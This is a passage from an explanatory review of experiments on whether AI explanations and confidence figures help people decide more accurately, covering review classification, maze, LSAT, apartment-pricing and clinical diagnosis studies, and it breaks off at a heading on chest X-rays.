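Every group with AI help scored higher than both people working alone and the AI alone. On beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%, while people who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89%. Compared with working alone, the same help raised people's scores by 2.2% on book reviews and 20.1% on LSAT questions. Book reviews left less room for improvement because people and the AI tended to make mistakes on the same reviews.

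Adding explanations did not measurably improve accuracy. On beer reviews, people who also saw reasons for the AI's answer got 88% right, compared with 89% for those who did not (p = 0.24), and the differences for book reviews and LSAT questions were no clearer. With around 100 people per group, the experiment could have missed a gain of a percentage point or so, but it is good evidence against a large one.

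The beer reviews also show why it is hard for explanations to improve on confidence figures. The AI was right about 24 of the 25 reviews on which it was most confident, and about 18 of the other 25. Suppose someone accepts its answers to the first 25 and judges the rest alone, getting 82% of them right. They will average 44.5 correct answers out of 50, or 89%, which matches the team's actual score without any explanation. Real participants may not have followed this rule, and the second 25 may have been harder for people too. But to improve on that score, an explanation would have to expose the AI's one mistake in the first 25 or help people with the reviews on which it was less confident.

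Explanations also changed how often people accepted the AI's advice, which the averages don't show. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, reasons for the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Beer reviews had only two possible answers, so this means people accepted more of both the right and the wrong advice. The AI was right on 42 reviews and wrong on 8, so accepting one percentage point more of the right advice offset accepting about five points more of the wrong advice.

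Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw reasons for its answer did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the AI's mistakes on books obvious and learned to rely on it less. Their best-known conclusion, that explanations make people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it is right, therefore fits only two of their three tasks. It is also less well supported than the finding about overall accuracy, because they report significance tests for the averages but not for the results split by whether the AI was right.

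### What the adaptive explanations changed

In a pilot test, people who saw reasons for both answers were less likely to accept the AI's mistakes, but they also gained less from its correct answers. The adaptive explanations were meant to help people reject the mistakes and still benefit from the correct answers. They partly worked. When the AI was unsure, people agreed with it less often than if they had seen reasons for only one answer. But their final answers were no more accurate than when they saw only the AI's confidence figures.

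A person who doubts the AI's answer still has to find a better one. The AI's confident mistakes were even harder to catch, because the adaptive explanations included no counter-argument in those cases. Hand-picked highlights did no better than LIME's, so the quality of the automatic explanations was probably not the main problem.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed the LSAT results to find out where people lost points. They compared participants with an ideal decision-maker who accepted the AI's answer as often as they did, but always on the best questions. Participants followed the AI too often, but they lost few points that way. They lost far more by following it on the wrong questions. Simply making people more sceptical would therefore not have helped much.

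People can also lose more by rejecting an AI's advice than by accepting it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, combined ten datasets in which people received advice without explanations, including Bansal's beer and book reviews. People adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it disagreed and was wrong. Since the AI was usually right, people rejected good advice in about 14% of all cases and gave up a correct answer for bad advice in about 3%. In the datasets that also tested explanations, Berger and colleagues found that explanations did not consistently improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

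### How participants used "Marvin"

Bansal and colleagues asked participants how they had used information from the AI, which was called Marvin. Two researchers sorted 409 of the replies. A quarter of these participants had made their own decision first and then checked it against Marvin's, and 22% had mostly ignored Marvin. The share who ignored it was 11% for LSAT questions, 23% for beer and 30% for books, so participants tended to ignore Marvin more on tasks where it had less to offer.

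Among people who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning, while 9% had used the highlights to read faster. Checking was especially rare on the LSAT, where it meant working through an argument. Later researchers have argued that explanations help mainly when checking takes little effort.

Some people instead followed a simple rule based on the confidence figures. One wrote, "If Marvin was above 85% confidence, I took his word for it."

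People liked the explanations more than their own task scores justified. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the hand-picked adaptive explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. The gap was larger for books and LSAT questions. The survey did not ask about trust, so the "blind trust" that Bansal and colleagues warn about is what Lee and See call reliance.

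### Confidence and explanations in income predictions

Zhang and colleagues had already tested confidence figures with an AI that was only moderately better than people. In their first experiment, 72 online workers guessed whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and how often people with each characteristic earned that much. After 20 practice cases, they made 40 predictions. Each time, they first answered alone, then saw information from the AI and chose between their own answer and the AI's. Some saw the AI's confidence, and some had to choose without seeing its prediction. They received $3, gained 5 cents for each correct answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

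The researchers selected cases evenly across the AI's confidence levels, which gave it more difficult cases than usual. The AI got 75% right, compared with 65% for people alone. Participants who saw confidence figures chose the AI's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who did not see them chose it about equally often at every confidence level. Showing the figures therefore made people rely on the AI more when it was more likely to be right, which is what many researchers hope explanations will do.

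Yet the final answers were no more accurate. The AI's confidence tended to be low on cases that people also found difficult, and people were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level. So someone who correctly doubted an uncertain prediction usually had no better answer.

A second experiment replaced the confidence figures with bars showing how much each fact had raised or lowered the prediction. The bars improved neither the pattern of reliance nor accuracy. Zhang and colleagues compared only nine people who saw the bars with groups of nine from the first experiment, so the result can rule out little more than a very large benefit.

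They do offer a plausible reason why such bars might fail. In theory, someone could tell that the AI was unsure if the bars for and against nearly cancelled out. But people without training may only check whether the longest bar makes sense. For example, marital status seems a sensible reason to predict a higher income, but it often appears beside both confident and uncertain predictions.

### The one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms

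Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people notice a model's mistakes more easily when they can see exactly how it works. In four experiments with 3,800 online workers, people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The simplest version used this formula for apartments on New York's Upper West Side:

*Price* = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, who each received $2.50 regardless of accuracy. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its prediction. The researchers also varied whether the model used two facts about the apartment or eight, but chose apartments for which both versions predicted almost the same price. After ten practice apartments, participants priced twelve more. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price.

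People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. They also reported slightly more confidence in the model than people who saw the eight-fact version without its formula, but this difference did not recur in the second experiment. They followed the model no more closely (p = 0.5). According to Bansal and colleagues' summary, unaided people were off by an average of $331,000, people with the model's help by $232,000 and the model alone by $200,000, so people would have done better by copying the model.

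The last apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula puts it at $1,516,000, including $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the model's prediction than people who couldn't (p = 0.003), even though they could work out how much the extra bathrooms added. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average.

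The explanation was the model itself, so it cannot have failed because it described the model inaccurately. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the harmful effect of the formula disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 people, the effect returned among those who received no warning. Those who saw a message pointing out the unusual number of bedrooms and bathrooms corrected the model more, and among them seeing the formula no longer made a clear difference.

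The researchers invented the apartment, so it had no true price. They also used a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000 but which the two-fact model priced at $1,190,000. In each of the first two experiments, people without a model came closer to the sale price than people with one.

### Experts, high stakes and repeated use

None of these experiments tested experts at their own work. An expert might catch a bad reason that a novice would accept, and might know things the AI doesn't, which gives the pair more chances to correct each other. Zhang and colleagues tried to imitate this second advantage by withholding marital status from one version of their AI and telling participants they had done so. This made no clear difference, but one extra fact gives a person much less knowledge than years of training. Expertise can also help people explain away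 a problem, as some data scientists did with nonsensical charts.

The stakes were also low, since a mistake cost a few cents in two of the studies and nothing in the third. If a patient could die, people might examine explanations more carefully, but they might also follow the AI to avoid blame. Counting correct answers also treats all mistakes alike, although missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary test.

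Most participants finished in under an hour, too little time to develop the complacency that the Royal Majesty's officers may have developed over years of reliable service. They also learned after every answer whether they had been right, and a few changed their approach as a result. One book reviewer stopped taking Marvin's advice after two mistakes. A loan officer, by contrast, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

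When people see the AI's answer may matter as much as whether it is explained. Bansal's participants saw it from the start, which makes independent judgement difficult. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which a person and an AI answer separately and a second person decides between them when they disagree. They calculated from existing data that this procedure beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and beat explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse than explained advice in three comparisons, all involving hotel reviews that people could barely judge. The procedure needs the second person in roughly 20% to 50% of cases.

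People and an AI that are about equally accurate don't necessarily do better as a team than alone. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), people alone got 61.9% right and the AI got 60%. Teams got 61% when people had more time for cases where the AI was less confident, and 61.9% when they also saw explanations. People and the AI often made different mistakes, but the AI's wrong answers led people away from correct ones.

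Newer models have not removed this difficulty. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found relatively few cases in which people could correct the AI. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found more room for teamwork. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and an AI 65.3%. In 12.7% of all cases, the people were right and the AI was wrong, so always choosing the better answer would have given 78% accuracy. In practice, the AI's help changed people's accuracy by only a few percentage points and sometimes lowered it.

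## When people check the AI in mazes, puzzles and logic questions

Few of Bansal and colleagues' participants used an explanation to check the AI's reasoning. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people skip this check when it takes more effort than it is worth, so explanations often fail to stop them accepting wrong answers. If so, an explanation that makes checking much easier should help them catch mistakes.

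### The effort-and-benefit model

Vasconcelos and colleagues borrow their model from behavioural economics. Someone who receives an answer from an AI can copy it or engage with the task, either by solving it alone or by checking the AI's answer, using an explanation if there is one. Copying takes almost no effort but leads to a mistake whenever the AI is wrong. Engaging takes time and concentration but brings more reward, such as pay, professional success or enjoyment. In this model, people weigh the two options, largely unconsciously, and choose the one that seems more worthwhile.

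Suppose someone earns 50 cents for every maze they get right, with help from an AI that is right 80% of the time. Copying the AI's answer earns 40 cents a maze on average. Always finding the right exit earns 50, so it is worthwhile only if the extra effort feels like less than 10 cents' worth. Suppose also that solving a large maze alone feels like 25 cents' worth of effort, and tracing a path the AI has highlighted feels like 3. One path in five is wrong, and the person then has to solve the maze alone, which adds an average of 5 cents to the effort of checking. The table gives similar made-up figures for a small maze, and for a large maze where the AI describes its path in words.

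| Maze | What the AI shows | Effort of finding the right exit | Gain over copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Answer only | 4 cents | 6 cents |
| Small | Answer and highlighted path | 1.8 cents | 8.2 cents |
| Large | Answer only | 25 cents | −15 cents |
| Large | Answer and highlighted path | 8 cents | 2 cents |
| Large | Answer and written directions | 20 cents | −10 cents |

On a small maze, a person can find the exit with or without the AI's path highlighted, so the explanation doesn't change how many wrong answers they accept. On a large maze, they copy the AI's answer when it has no explanation, but check it when the path is highlighted. Written directions contain the same information as highlighting, but following them is so tedious that the person goes back to copying the answer.

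If a correct maze paid only 1 cent, finding the right exit would earn a fifth of a cent more than copying the AI, and nobody would check its answer in any row of the table. Checking is also less worthwhile when the AI is more accurate. If the AI is right 98% of the time and a correct maze pays 50 cents, the gain from checking falls to 1 cent, too little to justify the effort of tracing the path.

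### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the model in five experiments with 731 online workers. Each maze had four exits, and people had to find the one that could be reached from the start. Small mazes were 10 squares wide, medium ones 25 and large ones 50. A simulated AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. When it was wrong, the path it gave as an explanation went through a wall. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted, which would be 25% for someone choosing exits at random.

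In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants saw only the AI's answer and half also saw its path highlighted on the maze. On large mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall. On small and medium mazes, highlighting made no clear difference. The researchers had predicted this for small mazes, but they had expected highlighting to help on medium ones.

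The evidence that highlighting reduces overreliance on the AI in large mazes is stronger than the evidence that it does so because large mazes are harder. The estimate for small mazes is so imprecise that the reduction there could be as large as the one estimated for large mazes.

The second experiment varied how hard the explanation was to use. It added 170 people who read the AI's path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". On both medium and large mazes, they accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the path highlighted. They did about as well as people who saw no explanation, so the directions neither helped nor made people more likely to accept wrong answers. If people accepted answers just because they came with an explanation, the directions should have increased overreliance.

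A small exploratory experiment made the AI's mistakes even more obvious. For 16 people, the highlighted path stopped where it hit a wall, and for another 15 it turned blue there. The 15 who saw the blue path had about 45 chances to accept a wrong answer, and none of them did. People do reject an answer when they can see at a glance that it is wrong, but a real AI could rarely mark its own mistakes like this, because a program that could tell where its path crossed a wall could look for a better path instead.

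The fourth experiment tested the effect of pay. On large mazes, 114 people earned 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when the pay was higher. Highlighting again reduced overreliance, and its estimated effect was larger than that of the extra pay.

Finally, 76 people chose between doing a maze without the AI's path for 100 credits and doing it with the path for less. The computer repeatedly adjusted the lower sum to measure how much pay each person would give up for the explanation. On medium mazes, people gave up about 19 credits (just under 2 cents) more for highlighting than for written directions. They also valued highlighting more on medium mazes than on small ones.

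This last experiment partly answers the objection that, whenever an explanation fails, the model's defenders can say afterwards that the task was too easy or the explanation too hard to follow. For example, Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that in Bansal's experiment the reviews may have been too easy and the LSAT arguments too complicated. Measuring separately how much people value an explanation makes it possible to predict where it will help, but nobody had taken that measurement in Bansal's experiment.

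The mazes were also unusually favourable to explanations, because every wrong path contained a visible error. The team chose them after trying a more everyday task, answering questions about Wikipedia text, with the AI's answer highlighted in either one paragraph or five. The effect seemed small, so they stopped those two studies early and didn't report the figures. They suspect that the longer text wasn't hard enough, since many participants said they had skimmed it for the relevant words. The large-maze result did hold up in a second experiment.

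The experiments also concern reliance, not trust. The researchers tried to keep differences in trust from affecting the results, for example by not telling people how accurate the AI was.

### Higher stakes and longer thinking

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) found that people relied on AI less carefully when mistakes mattered more, the opposite of what the result for pay suggests. In an online experiment, 52 participants diagnosed an invented bone disease from X-rays of computer-generated creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right about 28 of the 40 X-rays and gave no explanations. Some participants read that the disease was mild and that they could earn a £1.50 bonus. Others read that it was life-threatening, and that they could earn £4.50 but would start to lose it if they got fewer than 90% right.

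When they had the AI's advice, people in the high-stakes group took longer over their diagnoses but were no more accurate, and they made more mistakes on the X-rays that the AI got wrong. When the advice was wrong, they kept a median share of 0.33 of their right initial answers (Schemmer and colleagues' second ratio), compared with 0.42 in the low-stakes group (p = 0.054). People who thought for longer were more likely to keep a right answer in the low-stakes group, but not in the high-stakes group.

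The experiment was small, and the stakes may not have felt different to the two groups, because both gave the importance of the diagnosis a median rating of 5 out of 5. Johnson suggests that people were unsure of their own judgement of the X-rays, so they deferred to the AI under pressure, perhaps to share the responsibility.

That would reconcile the result with the mazes. Higher pay can make people willing to check the AI's answer without making it any easier to check. Someone who traces a path through a maze will find out whether it crosses a wall. Someone who looks at an ambiguous X-ray for another ten seconds may learn nothing more, and the AI's answer is still on the screen.

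### Explanations that let people verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. It compares the ideal case to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. Colouring a network with three colours so that no two connected points match can take an enormous search, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once. A path through a maze is also easier to check than to find.

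When people can verify answers, even a poor AI is useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who is right 80% of the time alone and an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, they accept its answer in those cases and solve the other 90% themselves:

*Accuracy together* = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

The pair does slightly better than the person alone and far better than the AI alone, so it achieves complementary performance. The calculation assumes the person is equally accurate on cases the AI gets right and cases it gets wrong.

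Whether an explanation lets people check the AI's answer depends on the task as much as on the format. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence in a reliable encyclopedia that confirms it, the reader doesn't need to check anything else. But if it says that a film review is positive and highlights some praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest of the review, which may call the film terrible.

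Most AI explanations are of the second kind, showing what influenced the AI but not whether its answer is right. Fok and Weld give two reasons why such explanations seldom help. An AI can have a plausible reason for a wrong answer, so the explanation raises no suspicion. It can also have a bad reason for a right answer, and a person who notices may reject the answer.

An explanation's fidelity to the model therefore matters little for a single decision. A chatbot could guess an answer and then write a valid proof of it. The proof would misdescribe how the chatbot reached the answer, but a reader could still use it to confirm the answer. A list of every numerical weight in a large model would be perfectly faithful but no help. Fidelity matters more to someone repairing a model, like the workers who used LIME to find irrelevant words.

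Fok and Weld support the theory with 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies. They judge that the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five of the tests, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone, which is called complementary performance. Of the other 24 tests, 21 did not achieve it. In the remaining three, which include Bansal's reviews and LSAT questions, the pair did better than either alone, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

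The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. The five successes include the maze experiments, where highlighting made people more accurate on large mazes than the answer alone did. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues don't report testing whether people with highlighting beat both the AI and people working alone.

Explanations can also help people judge answers without letting them verify those answers. Biran and McKeown's written justifications improved people's judgement of predictions, but Fok and Weld list that study among the failures because its task was to predict stock prices and the person and AI together did not beat whichever of them did better alone. No explanation can prove what a share will cost tomorrow, whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether a prisoner will reoffend, so the theory predicts little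 benefit from any explanation for many of the decisions that worry people most.

Loans also show a problem with the usual definition of overreliance. Suppose an AI recommends lending to two applicants with identical records, and only one repays. By the usual definition, a lender who follows the advice relies on it appropriately in one case and too much in the other. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the person followed whichever was more likely to be right, human or AI, given what was known at the time. By that standard, a worker who copies the AI's answer to a very large maze may be choosing sensibly, even if the answer is wrong and the experimenter records it as overreliance.

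### Visual puzzles and law-school logic

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared kinds of help on two tasks. In one, people studied eight panels of shapes and chose which of eight others completed the pattern, as in intelligence tests. In the other, they answered LSAT questions. The participants were university students, who earned 10 shekels for each correct answer.

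In the first experiment, 27 students answered puzzles alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation, either in words or as a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI. Seeing the AI's answer made them more accurate. The explanation then made them more confident but no more accurate. The student and the AI initially disagreed in 206 cases. In these cases, when the AI was wrong, students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after they saw the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%, which could easily be chance.

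The second experiment had 100 students in five groups. One group worked alone, one saw only the AI's answer, and the other three also saw a written explanation, a heatmap or the probability the AI gave each option. The researchers picked ten puzzles for each group with AI help so that the AI would be right about six of them.

Nothing added to the AI's answer improved accuracy significantly over showing the answer alone. Students who read written explanations recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. Each group had 20 people, with four AI errors per person, so these rates represent 13 and 30 recoveries out of 80. The differences in recovery between the groups were not statistically significant, and the November 2026 revision of the paper presents them as descriptive only.

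The comparison also involved two different AI systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model from 2025, supplied the answers and written explanations, while a neural network trained on this type of puzzle supplied the probabilities. Each group's ten puzzles depended on which ones its AI got wrong, so one group may have faced errors that were easier to spot.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated what the score would be if a computer chose between the AI's answer and the student's. The computer would use the AI's answer if the AI's top probability was more than 10 percentage points above the next one, and otherwise keep the student's. This rule scored higher than any group of students. The calculation reused the answers of the 20 students who had seen probabilities, so the rule still needs a test on new people.

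In the LSAT experiment, eighty students in four groups answered ten questions with help from GPT-5, which was again right about six. This time, students who read the model's explanations were more accurate and recovered from more errors than students who saw only the answer, the model's probabilities, or the expert-written explanations that Bansal and colleagues had used. Students also found the model's explanations clearer than the expert ones, but the groups didn't differ significantly in how much they trusted the AI.

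Both theories can explain part of this contrast. To check a written explanation of a visual puzzle, a student has to translate sentences back into shapes, much as people had to translate written directions into a path through the maze. An explanation of a logic question is already in words, like the question itself. The probabilities were also less useful for spotting errors on the LSAT, because GPT-5 often gave its wrong answers a very high probability.

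The LSAT result is harder to reconcile with Fok and Weld's list, which counts Bansal's LSAT explanations among those that don't allow verification. Those explanations did worse than GPT-5's in the new experiment, so whether readers can check an argument may depend on how well it is written. Cohen and colleagues had also asked GPT-5 for a sentence or two about every option. If this let students compare the options, it was similar to the help Fok and Weld recommend for finding the nearest of three exits from a maze, which is to show the shortest path to each.

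These interpretations are guesses, since the two tasks used different models, explanations and probabilities. The LSAT finding is also based on 20 people per group, and the paper prints the same test statistic for accuracy and for recovery from errors, which may be a copying mistake. The finding is still a useful counterexample to the view that explanations only persuade, because the students who read GPT-5's explanations were the best at both rejecting its wrong answers and accepting its right ones.

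### Making people think before they accept advice

If people won't check the AI's answer because copying it is easier, a designer can make copying harder. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to do this in *To Trust or to Think*. They call them "cognitive forcing functions", a medical term for checklists, pauses and other devices that interrupt a snap judgement. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer.

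A simulated AI suggested ingredient replacements for meals and estimated how much each would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. For a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. In the ordinary designs, people saw the suggestion and explanation at once, and one version also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. In the forcing designs, people had to either give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the advice.

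The table shows results for 199 people, who each used two of the designs or exploratory variants of them. Ratings are on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main source of carbohydrates, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| "The system was complex" | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
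| "I would like to use this system frequently" | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trust in the AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |

Designs that forced people to think reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%, but people without any AI still did much better on the quarter of meals that the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the forcing designs must have made people less accurate on the meals that the AI got right. The averages imply that people found the main source on roughly 72% of those meals with the ordinary designs and 67% with the forcing ones. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

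Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off in which people handled wrong advice best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The direct comparison supports this only weakly. People found the forcing designs more complex, but the small drops in liking and trust could be due to chance, and they didn't find the task harder.

The drops were clearer among people who enjoy mental effort, as measured by a short questionnaire. Their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and their liking from 3.75 to 3.44. They also gained the most. When the AI was wrong, the share of meals for which they got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2% to 11%. Among everyone else it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Forcing may therefore be least helpful to the people who are least inclined to check on their own.

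The effort-and-benefit model fits these results fairly well. A 30-second wait removes much of the time people save by copying, so they may as well think about the meal. But the wait doesn't make the AI's mistakes easier to see, and the explanations here covered the suggested replacements, not whether the AI had identified the right ingredient to replace.

### Explanations that change with trust

Forcing everyone to slow down also slows people who already doubt the AI too much. In *Adjust for Trust*, Tejas Srinivasan and Jesse Thomason tried adjusting the help to each person's current trust in the AI. Members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed invented patients. In each of 30 cases, people answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned who had been right and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

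Trust predicted whether people followed the AI. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Across versions of the experiment, the correlation between the trust rating and the rate of switching to the AI's answer ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. These correlations are so high partly because the researchers averaged many decisions at each level of trust, which smooths out differences between individuals.

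When trust was 4 or lower, the AI added a few sentences supporting its answer. When the person and the AI had initially disagreed, this reduced rejection of right answers by 13% to 31%, depending on the task. When trust was above 8, the AI instead gave reasons why its answer might be wrong, which reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10% to 23%. Accuracy rose in both situations, and using both kinds of explanation in one session worked better than using either alone.

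Giving everyone a supporting explanation every time was less effective, and it made the doctors less accurate. So the same explanation can correct the judgement of someone who trusts the AI too little and mislead someone who doesn't. An experiment that averages over both groups could find no effect, even if explanations strongly affected each group in opposite directions.

Part of the benefit may come from slowing people down, since they had to wait 15 seconds after seeing a supporting explanation before they could give a final answer. In a further experiment, a 10-second pause without any explanation also reduced mistakes among people with high trust, although a message saying that the AI was thinking did not help those with low trust. The groups are also hard to compare because the AI's behaviour affects people's trust, so those who reach a low trust rating after reading explanations may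 differ from those who reach it without them.

The method also depends on knowing how much someone trusts the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate this from people's behaviour during the task, but none of their methods could reliably identify when trust was too low or too high. A working system would have to keep asking people how much they trust it, as the experimenters did after every case.

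## Doctors shown explained diagnoses

Few participants in the studies described so far were experts doing their own work. Experiments on clinicians suggest that expertise gives some protection against wrong advice, largely because specialists are less likely to follow an AI's advice at all.

### Hospital clinicians and a biased AI

Sarah Jabbour, a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, told the medical news outlet The Hospitalist that regulators had suggested explanations could reduce the harm from biased AI, but that nobody had established whether they do. She and her colleagues tested this in an experiment published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. They recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged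 whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

Clinicians diagnosed two patients without help and were right 73% of the time. For three more patients, they saw predictions from a standard AI model, and for another three, they saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw highlighting on the X-rays that showed what had influenced the model. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with working alone, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

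| | Predictions only | Predictions and highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises the experiment as showing that explanations did not mitigate the biased model's effects. Highlighting recovered about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Explanations therefore did not undo all the harm, but the experiment can't rule out that they undid more than half of it.

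The highlighting did show the fault by marking irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Ribeiro's students had spotted a similar flaw when LIME showed them the snow behind a husky. The clinicians' task may have been harder because ribs lie across the lungs in a chest X-ray, so highlighted bone can look like highlighted lung. They were also experts in treating hospital patients rather than in reading X-rays.

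The main results are about accuracy, so they don't show whether clinicians followed the biased model because they trusted it or because they were unsure of the X-ray and had nothing better to go on.

### Dermatologists and melanoma

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, measured trust as well as accuracy. They built an AI to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles using the features dermatologists look for. Fourteen dermatologists marked these features on 3,611 images, and the AI learned to detect them. It diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two melanoma features, then named the features and outlined them on the image. The named features therefore determined its diagnosis, whereas LIME only approximates a model's behaviour.

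The 116 participants, nearly all dermatologists, judged 15 images three times, with at least two weeks between rounds. They worked alone in the first round, saw the AI's diagnosis in the second, and also saw its explanation in the third. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles that doctors identified correctly.

| | Alone | AI's diagnosis | Diagnosis and explanation |
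|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreed with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis, out of 10 | – | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Trust in the AI's diagnosis, out of 10 | – | 6.7 | 7.0 |

The AI's diagnosis made doctors more accurate, but adding the explanation raised accuracy by less than a point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.34). Chanda and colleagues report increases of 17.5% in trust and 12.3% in confidence, which sound much larger than the changes in the table. Average trust and average confidence, calculated from figures elsewhere in their paper, each rose by only about 3.5%.

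The discrepancy probably arises because the researchers averaged the percentage change for each image. If a doctor's trust goes from 2 to 4 on one image and from 4 to 2 on another, the changes are +100% and −50%. Their average is +25%, although the doctor's average trust is still 3. The explanations seem to have raised trust by only about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale.

Little evidence suggests that the extra trust went to the right diagnoses. Agreement with the AI's wrong diagnoses rose by 4.8 percentage points, although the confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.2 to a rise of 10.9. Doctors could also see from the explanations whether the AI had found "strong evidence" or only "some evidence" of a feature, but their trust in it was almost exactly the same when it was confident (6.95) as when it wasn't (6.96).

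Trust depended much more on whether the AI agreed with the doctor. Doctors rated their trust in the AI at 7.55 when its diagnosis matched theirs and 4.8 when it didn't. When both diagnosed melanoma, trust was also slightly higher if the AI named the features that the doctor had chosen in the first round. Agreement was a poor guide to how much to trust the AI here. The AI's balanced accuracy was 81%, compared with 66% for the doctors alone, so when they disagreed, the AI was more likely to be right.

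Every doctor saw the explanations last, and no group saw the plain AI twice. Some of the extra confidence could therefore have come from seeing the same moles a third time, although the researchers did not tell the doctors that the images were repeats.

The team got a better result for accuracy in a follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), which tracked dermatologists' eyes as they judged 16 images with an improved AI. Among 76 dermatologists, balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% when the AI gave only a diagnosis to 82.7% when it also gave explanations (p = 0.013). Thirty-four did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. The new version showed only the explanation the AI was most confident in, and doctors no longer had to rate their trust and confidence. Either change might have made the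 explanations easier to use. But everyone again used the AI with explanations second, so practice could have contributed to the gain.

The eye-tracking also showed that, with explanations on the screen, doctors' eyes settled on an average of 16.7 points when they agreed with the AI and 22.7 when they disagreed. Doctors may therefore look least closely at an AI's mistake when they have made the same mistake themselves.

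### Two ways to explain a chest X-ray

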